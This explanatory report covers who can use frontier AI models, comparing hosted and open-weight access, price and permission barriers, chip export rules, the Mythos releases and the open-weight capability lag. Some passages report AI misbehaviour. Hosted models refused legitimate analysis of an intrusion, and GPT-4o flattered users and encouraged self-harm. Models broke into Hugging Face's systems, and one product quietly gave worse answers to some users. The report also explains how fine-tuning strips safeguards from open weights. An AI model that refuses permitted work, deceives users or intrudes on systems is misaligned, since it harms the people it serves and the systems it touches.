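# Who May Run the Most Capable AI Models: Access as a Question of Policy and of Cost

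## What it means to run an AI model, and who controls that

Access to an AI model covers who can use it, on what terms, and who sets those terms. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, because few organisations can afford to build one. A developer can keep such a model for its own staff, sell access to anyone or only to chosen customers, or publish the model so that others can run it without asking. Governments can add their own rules. Some people cannot use a model because they cannot afford it, and others because a company or a law prevents them.

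How much control a developer or a government has depends largely on a mundane matter, namely whose computers hold the model.

### Weights and inference

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Models differ mostly in their weights, which are very long lists of numbers that the developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training to improve the outputs. GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights, and the largest current models have hundreds of times as many. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

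Running the finished model is called inference, and it is separate from training. For each request, a computer uses the model's weights to calculate an output from the user's input. This requires the weights, some code and enough hardware, but not the developer's help.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a chapter on the safe deployment of AI, describes a file of model weights as both information and a tool. People can inspect the file, copy it and pass it on. On the right computer, they can also use it to finish an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. A developer who hands over the file gives away both the information and the tool, while one who keeps it can still let others use the tool. The file is also worth stealing because whoever has it can run the model, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025.

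### Hosted access

Hosted access is the usual commercial arrangement. The weights stay on the provider's computers, and users reach the model over the internet, either through an application such as a chatbot or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

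Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can attach conditions to each one. It can charge by the amount of text. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists one of the company's Claude models at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. The provider can also log what customers ask, trace abuse to an account, filter requests and answers, refuse certain customers or uses, and limit how often anyone uses the model. It can set different rules for different uses. Under its early rules for GPT-3, OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage, banned spam, and decided case by case on sensitive uses like writing social media posts.

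A host can also withdraw a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to decline certain requests. Others, such as filters, monitoring, and checks on who the customer is, operate outside the model. All of them are additions to a system that works without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview mentions a "helpful only" version, which existed during training and had no safeguards.

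Bengio and colleagues found that attacks on the safeguards of hosted models succeed less often than they used to, but still at a fairly high rate. These safeguards also block legitimate work. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face's staff turned to two of Anthropic's hosted models to analyse the intrusion. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that those models refused much of the task because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. Hugging Face finished the analysis with a version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

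### Open-weight release

Anyone can download, modify and run the weights of an open-weight model, on their own machines or rented ones. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses most of the control a host would have over that copy. It cannot meter the copy's use or see the requests sent to it. The developer can still earn money by hosting the model or adapting it for particular customers, but a customer who dislikes the terms can take the same weights elsewhere. It can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but the licence is hard to enforce. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence explicitly prohibited.

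Nobody can recall published weights, because other people have copies. A site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but copies remain on private disks and other sites. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not do with those copies what it had done with GPT-4o. A developer can release a corrected version, but it reaches only those who choose to install it.

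A developer can therefore open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count this asymmetry among the defining features of the problem. Their view carries some weight because half of the project came from Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, which has a commercial interest in publishing weights. (The other half came from Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety.)

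Someone who holds a copy of a model can also disable its safeguards. Filters and monitors are separate programs, and a person who runs the model privately can leave them out. Trained refusals are harder to remove, but they are part of the model's weights, which the holder can change by fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards of any model, so protective techniques can only make this harder. Thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Users sometimes weaken the refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data.

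A more durable protection is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times as well as defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. But Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering and poorly on narrower topics, and one attempt on gpt-oss had little effect. Nobody yet knows how well filtering can work where the harmful and useful skills are nearly the same, as with attacking and defending computer networks.

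Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

### What "open" means

People call a model "open" for at least four reasons: it may be free, anyone may be able to sign up to use it, its weights may be downloadable, or it may be reproducible, meaning that its developer has disclosed enough about the data and training for outsiders to rebuild it.

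A model can have some of these properties without the others. A company can offer a chatbot to the public for free without ever releasing the weights. Meta lets people download its Llama models but attaches a restrictive licence and doesn't release the training code. The BigScience project released the data and code for its BLOOM model as well, but the licence limits what users may do with it.

The strictest usage comes from software, where "open source" has an established meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that meaning, issued a definition for AI in October 2024. According to ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available*, a system qualifies only if people may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* criticises "openwashing", in which companies call a system open source while its licence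 contains restrictions the open-source tradition does not accept.

Accounts differ on whether the definition requires training data to be public. Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, an essay for the Wilson Center, takes it to require this. According to the summary in Slashdot's *We Finally Have an 'Official' Definition For Open Source AI*, it requires only enough information for somebody to "substantially" recreate the model, including where the data came from and how others could obtain or license it. Frank thinks the distinction between open-weight and open-source matters little to most users, who treat the two as the same because the weights alone give them the savings, the freedom to customise and the chance to inspect the model.

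Who may run a model depends on whether its weights are available, because that determines whether the developer keeps control. Once the weights can be downloaded, the developer can no longer monitor use, refuse users or withdraw the model, whatever its price or licence and whether or not its training data has been released. A model is "open-weight" if its weights can be downloaded and "closed" if they stay private, even if the model is on sale to the general public.

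### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

The dispute over publishing language models took its present shape on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to release the full model's weights. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) cited the danger of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, and OpenAI released only a much smaller version. The company knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit their number at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. In May it called its method staged release, which meant publishing larger and larger versions with time between them to study the effects. About nine months after the announcement, OpenAI published the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

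In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API and kept the weights private, partly for commercial reasons and partly for fear of misuse. In January 2022, Shevlane named this approach "structured access" and argued that developers should think less about which information to publish and more about how to let people use models under controls. He did not count OpenAI's early release of smaller GPT-2 models as an example, because a smaller model is worse at nearly everything, not only at causing harm.

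Other companies published their models' weights instead. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, the French company Mistral released its first model that September, and Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights in July 2024.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's closed model o1 on several standard tests. That August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

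On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, even as a hosted service, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected partner organisations could use it, for defensive work. Anthropic's own safety policy did not require this, and a senior employee told Axios that the company had never formally planned a general release of this version (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*). Whereas OpenAI had withheld a model file in 2019, Anthropic withheld a service over which it would have kept all the powers of a host. It said it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

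## Price and permission as separate barriers

In April 2026, Anthropic sold Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and at a high price. A small company that wanted to use it needed both Anthropic's permission and enough money to pay for it.

A person faces a permission barrier if a developer, a host or a law would stop them from running the model even if it were free. They face a cost barrier if, even with permission, they could not pay for the service or for the hardware to run the model themselves.

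Whether price is a barrier depends on how much a person plans to use the model. At the listed price, it cost $37.50 to give Mythos Preview a million tokens of code and get back 100,000 tokens of analysis. Many hobbyists could pay that once, but few could do so every hour.

Price and permission can combine in four ways, all of which occurred in 2026. Two of the examples involve Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June.

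| | Can afford it | Cannot afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Has permission | A Claude subscriber in the first week of July, whose plan included some use of Fable 5 | A home user who downloads Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that needs data-centre hardware |
| Lacks permission | The same subscriber in late June, when Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 because of a US export order | A university laboratory in April with a small budget and no invitation to use Mythos Preview |

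The laboratory in the last cell needs both permission and computing power. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains of a "permissioned frontier" in which a few companies decide who may work with the best models, and that universities cannot get enough computing power. The research commons he proposes would have to supply both, since a grant for chips would not give a laboratory access to a closed model, and a laboratory with access would still have to pay for computing.

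### What permission depends on

Permission can depend on who the user is. Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. It offered Mythos 5 only to organisations it trusted to use the model for defence. This is an example of vetted access, in which the provider checks and approves users before giving them access. Other rules about identity, such as a minimum age, are much cruder.

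Permission can also depend on where the user is. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what people need in order to use a model, describes providers that block internet addresses from unsupported regions or exclude those regions in their terms of use. The June export order was based on nationality instead. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, so a French engineer in California lost permission and an American in Paris, on paper, did not.

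A provider can also admit a user but refuse particular requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests to Fable 5 for dangerous cybersecurity tasks. When they block a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get past them. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), at least 95% of sessions in the company's early data ran entirely on Fable 5. That figure is an average over all users, and someone who tests software for security flaws will presumably have requests blocked much more often than someone who drafts contracts.

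A user can pay for a model and receive replies without knowing that the provider has withheld part of the model's ability. Konwinski recounts that Anthropic adopted a policy under which one of its products could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

Finally, permission can depend on the date. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of its model GPT-5.6, and Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that the model would come out in stages instead. People in the later stages had done nothing to disqualify themselves and only had to wait.

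These rules differ in what a provider must know about its users to enforce them. A provider can enforce a release date without knowing who the users are, but it needs proof of nationality to enforce a rule about nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check that in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including the Americans the order allowed to keep using them.

Some proposals would take these decisions away from developers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) separates how capable a system may become from who may obtain it, and would have public bodies such as national AI safety institutes decide who may obtain it. Anyone could use modest systems for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones, under controls that tighten as capability rises, and only vetted organisations could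 use the strongest. A system's tier would depend on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. Price is not a criterion, so a university could qualify for the top tier and still be unable to pay for it.

### Release and usable access

*Beyond Release* draws a related distinction between releasing a model and making it usable. It builds on its lead author's earlier paper, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which sorted systems into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. The later paper points out that such levels describe what a developer has made available, but not whether a given person can use it.

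Solaiman and colleagues divide usable access into three parts. "Resourcing" is the money and computing infrastructure that a model requires. "Technical usability" includes interfaces, the skill needed to run the model, and the speed of its responses. "Utility" is whether the model's abilities suit the user, such as whether it handles their language. In early 2025, Meta listed eight languages for its open-weight model Llama 3.1, not including Swahili. A Swahili speaker could have had permission, money and a working copy but still found the model of little use.

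Resourcing is nearly the same as the cost barrier. The paper's category of "personal eligibility", which covers age, country and similar restrictions, matches permission by identity and location. But Solaiman and colleagues place eligibility under technical usability, beside coding skill and slow responses, and place the developer's decision to publish or withhold the model under release, so refusals are split between two parts of the framework. Keeping them together is more useful for policy because a company or government makes each refusal and could reverse it, whereas nobody can give a person the skill to install a model simply by deciding to.

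The paper exposes a gap in the two-question test. Someone with free hardware and full permission may still lack the expertise to run a model, so a "no" to the first question shows a permission barrier only if someone has refused permission.

Solaiman and colleagues also observe that high costs can discourage malicious users and that free credits can help them. A high price can therefore keep out some of the people a permission rule would, but it excludes people based on their wealth, not their intentions. This incidental protection disappears as prices fall.

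### Free weights, free credits and a suspended subscription

Open weights are free to download but can be very expensive to run. One version of Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion weights. They fill 810 gigabytes of memory at their original two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes when compressed to one byte each. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 when Solaiman and colleagues examined the model. They put the minimum cost of chips at $200,000 for the compressed version, which needs eight, and about $300,000 for the original, not including servers. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence may run the model, but most people can't afford the hardware.

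Renting is much cheaper for anyone who doesn't need the machines all day. The chips for DeepSeek V3, another open-weight model, cost at least $256,000. DeepSeek's own hosted service charged $1.10 per million output tokens, so the same money would have bought more than 230 billion tokens. But free weights do not guarantee a low price. Hosted access to Llama 3.1 cost $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens, more than the $3 and $15 Anthropic charged for its closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

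Unlike a laboratory with its own chips, a person who rents hardware because they cannot afford to buy it also needs a host's permission. Lack of money can therefore expose people to a permission barrier that open weights were supposed to remove. The barrier is lower than with a closed model, because any company with the hardware can host the same weights, and a user can try another host if one refuses.

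Anthropic gave usage credits to approved partners in Project Glasswing, the Mythos Preview programme. The credits lowered costs only for organisations that already had permission to use the model, and price was irrelevant to everyone else. Cost could still limit approved organisations that lacked enough credits, as the title of The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster* suggests.

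The subscribers who lost Fable 5 on 12 June faced a permission barrier, because they were already paying for it and paying more would not have restored it. That barrier lasted until 1 July. Subscribers on most paid plans could then spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they had to buy usage credits. The same person could therefore have faced a permission barrier and then a price barrier within four weeks.

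### Export controls on chips

A Chinese company that wants to run GLM-5.2 can download the weights, but it also needs chips, and the United States restricts sales of the most advanced ones to China. The company faces a permission barrier to buying those chips, which becomes a cost barrier to running the model, because it can still use older or Chinese-made chips, or fewer of them, and get less computing for its money. In this sense, export controls are a policy that affects the use of AI models by making it more expensive.

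The effect depends on substitutes being available. If a company could not get suitable chips at any price, the control would amount to a ban on running the model.

American policy on selling advanced chips to China has moved between refusing sales and pricing them. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, stopped presuming that it would deny licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now reviews applications case by case. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume among the conditions. Buyers can pay the tariff, but the cap limits supply however much they offer.

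For years these controls did not cover rented computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules. The bureau reaffirmed that opinion in 2014. A company that could not import a chip could therefore rent time on the same chip in another country.

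The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to close this gap on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already serve such customers on that scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Unlike controls on shipments, which depend mainly on a chip's destination, the rule applies according to who rents the chip and for what purpose.

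Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's briefing, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 750 H100s, going by the chip's published speed, and running one copy of Llama 3.1 takes about a dozen. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips to run a large open-weight model for its own staff, as long as the data centre and any others linked to it had a combined total below the threshold. Training a leading model or serving millions of customers would take far more chips.

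The rule will probably leave Chinese companies with fewer places to rent at scale and make them pay more. It was less than three weeks old in early December 2026, too recent for good evidence on prices. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced and which would have put some model weights under export control.

### Danger or a shortage of chips

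A developer with too few chips to serve the public must turn customers away, and from outside this can look the same as withholding a dangerous model. From the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, critics accused it of using talk of safety to hide such a shortage. Pouladian (2026), in *The Compute Confession*, argued on 7 April that the real constraint was hardware and that Anthropic could not afford to run its own model. A day later, Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s New Model, The Mythos Wolf, Glasswing and Alignment*, considered the security concerns genuine but listed other reasons for withholding the model: Anthropic could not serve it at scale, wanted to stop Chinese companies from training their own models on its outputs, and preferred business customers.

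A leak had already given the critics some evidence. In March, Fortune's *Anthropic says testing Mythos powerful new AI model after data leak* (2026) described a draft announcement that called the model expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos* quotes the draft as calling the model "very expensive for us to serve" and promising to make it "much more efficient before any general release". But the draft also warned of serious cybersecurity risks, so it supports both explanations.

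OpenAI pressed the point about capacity in a note to its investors that week, writing that "compute is now a product constraint", according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. In the note, OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. These figures come from a competitor promoting itself to its backers. Even if they are right, a smaller total does not show that Anthropic lacked the chips for this model.

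The US government had a similar worry. At the end of April an official confirmed that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give access to about 70 more companies and organisations. According to The Edge Singapore, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own use. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names the presidential adviser David Sacks among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors.

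Anthropic denied the accusation. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that the company said safety was its only motive. Lee adds that Anthropic's trouble keeping its services reliable had made the accusation louder.

Fable 5, a version with guardrails, went on public sale two months after Mythos Preview. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for those who regard the company's warnings as marketing, given how soon this release came. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Anthropic's Opus model of the time, while Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), cost twice as much as Opus. A forum analysis, *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*,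 had suggested that the high price reflected unsuitable hardware and might fall to about twice that of Opus by the end of 2026 as better machines came online. If cost had been holding the model back, one would expect the public release to coincide with a steep fall in price, as it did. But Anthropic had also spent those months on safeguards, and in the last month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them.

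Mythos 5 is better evidence because it shares its underlying model with Fable 5, so the two should cost about the same to serve. But from the day it released them, before the government's order, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. Mythos 5's missing safeguards can explain that difference, but a shortage of chips cannot.

That is weak evidence about April, when no public version existed. The most useful evidence would be Anthropic's internal records: how much capacity it could have spared, how much demand it expected at the listed price, and what its staff wrote when they chose a limited release. These might show that Anthropic had ample chips and still refused the public, which would make danger a sufficient reason, or that its safeguards were ready and it was waiting for hardware, which would make the shortage decisive. The way it rationed the model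 is also evidence, because a company that merely lacks chips can raise its price, cap each customer's use or keep a waiting list without asking what anyone intends to do. Anthropic chose partners for defensive work, which fits its account, although several of them, such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase, were customers that any AI company would want.

Anthropic probably restricted access because of both cost and safety. In its own draft, it treated cost as an obstacle to general release, so safety doesn't seem to have been the only reason, but its handling of Mythos 5 makes it hard to dismiss the safety concern as a pretext. How long such a restriction should last depends partly on which reason matters more, because new data centres can end a chip shortage within months but don't make a dangerous model safe to sell.

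## How quickly a new capability becomes cheap and freely available

Using an AI model of a given ability gets much cheaper every year, but using the best available model does not, because developers keep building better models that take more computing to run. How long a capability stays scarce depends on how fast its price falls and how soon someone publishes the weights of a model that has it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

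Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that more efficient training both makes existing capabilities cheaper and leads to new ones. Chips improve, and researchers find training methods that need less computation, so a dollar spent on training buys a better model than it did a year earlier. A developer can then match last year's performance for less money, so more developers can afford to reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A developer that spends as much as before gets a better model, which they call the performance effect.

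In slightly simplified notation, a model's performance is p = A(H(i)), where i is the money invested, H converts money into computing operations, and A converts operations into performance. Both functions rise over time, so the same investment yields better performance, and any fixed level of performance costs less to reach.

For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year. Two separate trends give nearly the same rate. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for this task every nine months. Together, these would cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

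Pilz and colleagues then imagine three developers with large, medium and small budgets, and a "Capability X" that appears once a model performs well enough. The richest developer reaches X first. The others follow as training gets cheaper, but by then the richest has a more capable model. In practice the leaders also raise their spending, which widens the gap. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The gap closes only where extra performance stops being useful, as with reading handwritten digits, which computers have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

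This basic model covers the cost of training and assumes that people use only models they have trained themselves. Almost everyone uses models trained by others, usually by renting them from a host or downloading them, so people can get a capability long before they could afford to train a model that has it. The price of use and the date of an open-weight release therefore matter more to them than the cost of training.

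### The price of a fixed level of performance

The research organisation Epoch AI measured how fast the price of using a model that reaches a given test score fell up to February 2025. Its researchers picked scores that models had already reached, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. For each score, they fitted a trend to the prices of later models that matched or beat it at a new low price. Across six tests and a range of scores, the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, it fell by a factor of 40 a year.

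Some of these trends are based on as few as four prices, and the steepest began after January 2024, so Epoch AI was unsure they would last. The analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which can be expensive per answer even at a low price per token because they write long intermediate workings before they answer.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) included reasoning models and calculated the cost of running a whole test by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price. Their price data run from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. On GPQA Diamond, it fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7 for the lowest, so the most recent abilities became cheap fastest.

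Gundlach and colleagues say their figures differ from Epoch AI's because they counted tokens, covered a later period and used a larger sample. The later period is the least convincing explanation, because Epoch AI found its steepest falls in 2024. Token counts don't seem to explain much either: when Epoch AI compared the two methods on six of its trends, the estimates that differed most were 200 and 400 times a year. The sample probably matters most. A line through four prices can be very steep if the first is a new model's launch price. Five to ten times a year is the safer figure for planning, since it rests on more models and includes the kind that now leads the field.

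Gundlach and colleagues credit part of this fall to better algorithms, so a price war cannot explain all of it. They measured open-weight models separately, because competing hosts have little room to overcharge for them, and adjusted for the falling price of chips. Prices still fell by a factor of about 3 each year.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest models on the same tests rose by between 3 and 18 times a year, mainly because newer models use far more tokens on each task. At one extreme, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Token prices explain little of the rise. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at its launch in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's averages, which assume three input tokens for every output token. On the same basis, Mythos Preview cost $50 in April 2026 and Fable 5 about $20 that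 June. A large job for one of the strongest models of late 2026 can still be cheap compared with human labour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, put the median cost of a successful attack on a simulated company network by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $168.

### How long a given budget has to wait

Suppose that using some capability costs P today and that the price falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it costs P divided by r^t. Setting that equal to a budget B and solving for t gives the wait in years:

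t = ln(P/B) / ln(r)

Analysing a million tokens of code with Mythos Preview cost $37.50 in April 2026. A hobbyist who wants to do that every hour might be able to spend $1 each time. If the price of this ability falls by a factor of 10 each year, it will reach $1 after ln(37.5)/ln(10), or about 1.6 years, in late 2027. If it falls by a factor of 5, that will take 2.25 years, until mid-2028. It would take 11 months at Epoch AI's median factor of 50, and almost 7 years at 1.7, the slowest rate Gundlach and colleagues found.

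How long someone waits to afford a new capability depends much more on r, the factor by which its price falls each year, than on their budget. If the price falls tenfold each year, someone with a tenth of the money waits only one year longer.

GPT-4 offers a rough check because its launch price was also $37.50 per million tokens. If prices fall 40-fold a year, a model that matched its score on the science questions should have cost less than $1 after 0.98 years. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku matched the score at $0.50 in March 2024, a few days less than a year after GPT-4's launch. This is not an independent test, because Haiku's price is one of the prices Epoch AI used to calculate the 40-fold rate. Prices also fall in jumps, when somebody releases a new model, so the formula cannot give an exact date. GPT-4 scored 33% on the questions, which were multiple-choice with four options, so it was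 not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

As the newest models become more expensive to run, each takes longer than the last to become affordable. If the cost of running the newest model triples each year while the price of a fixed ability falls tenfold, each year's best model takes about six months longer than the previous year's to come within the same budget (ln 3/ln 10 is 0.48 years).

The formula also assumes that somebody is willing to sell. If only one company has a capability and restricts access to it, nobody can undercut that company. The price starts to fall for everyone else when a competitor sells access to an equally capable model or someone publishes the weights of one.

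### Measuring the open-weight lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. For a dangerous capability, this is roughly the adaptation window, the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with that capability. Researchers measure the lag by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and comparing their release dates.

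In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months in cybersecurity. The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The longer figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. In the network AISI describes, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used only a few networks, none with active defenders.

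These figures are for the best open-weight model. AISI also tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which did not get as far through that network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the leaders in cybersecurity.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed the previous November. The scores are imprecise, with likely ranges of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5, so a one-month difference between two estimates of the lag means little.

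The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found a longer lag. In May, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. CAISI used a technique from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, and bases the chance of success on the difference between them. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's, and it would solve 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

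DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models only two months old. Most of the disagreement with CAISI comes from the choice of tests. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that developers could not have trained on. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Public tests can overstate a model's ability if its developer has, deliberately or not, trained it on similar questions. Many are also now so easy for the best models that their scores can differ only slightly.

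The same thing happened with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity, CAISI found it comparable to Opus 4.6, as AISI had on its narrow tasks. The four-month figure is more credible because two governments' testers reached the same result with largely different tests.

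CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones, but this makes little difference because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
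| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag is shorter than in 2024, when an earlier Epoch AI study that Gundlach and colleagues cite put it at about a year. Since late 2025 it has shown no clear direction. AISI reports that the lag in cybersecurity has narrowed since the open-weight models released between January and September 2025, which were 6 to 10 months behind. But Epoch AI's general average rose from three months to four, and its summary page, *Open-weight models*, puts the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months for offensive cyber skills. These groups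 use different tests, so their figures cannot be read as a trend, and a difference of two months could come from the choice of tests alone.

The lag also depends on when models are released. It is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out and grows until the next one.

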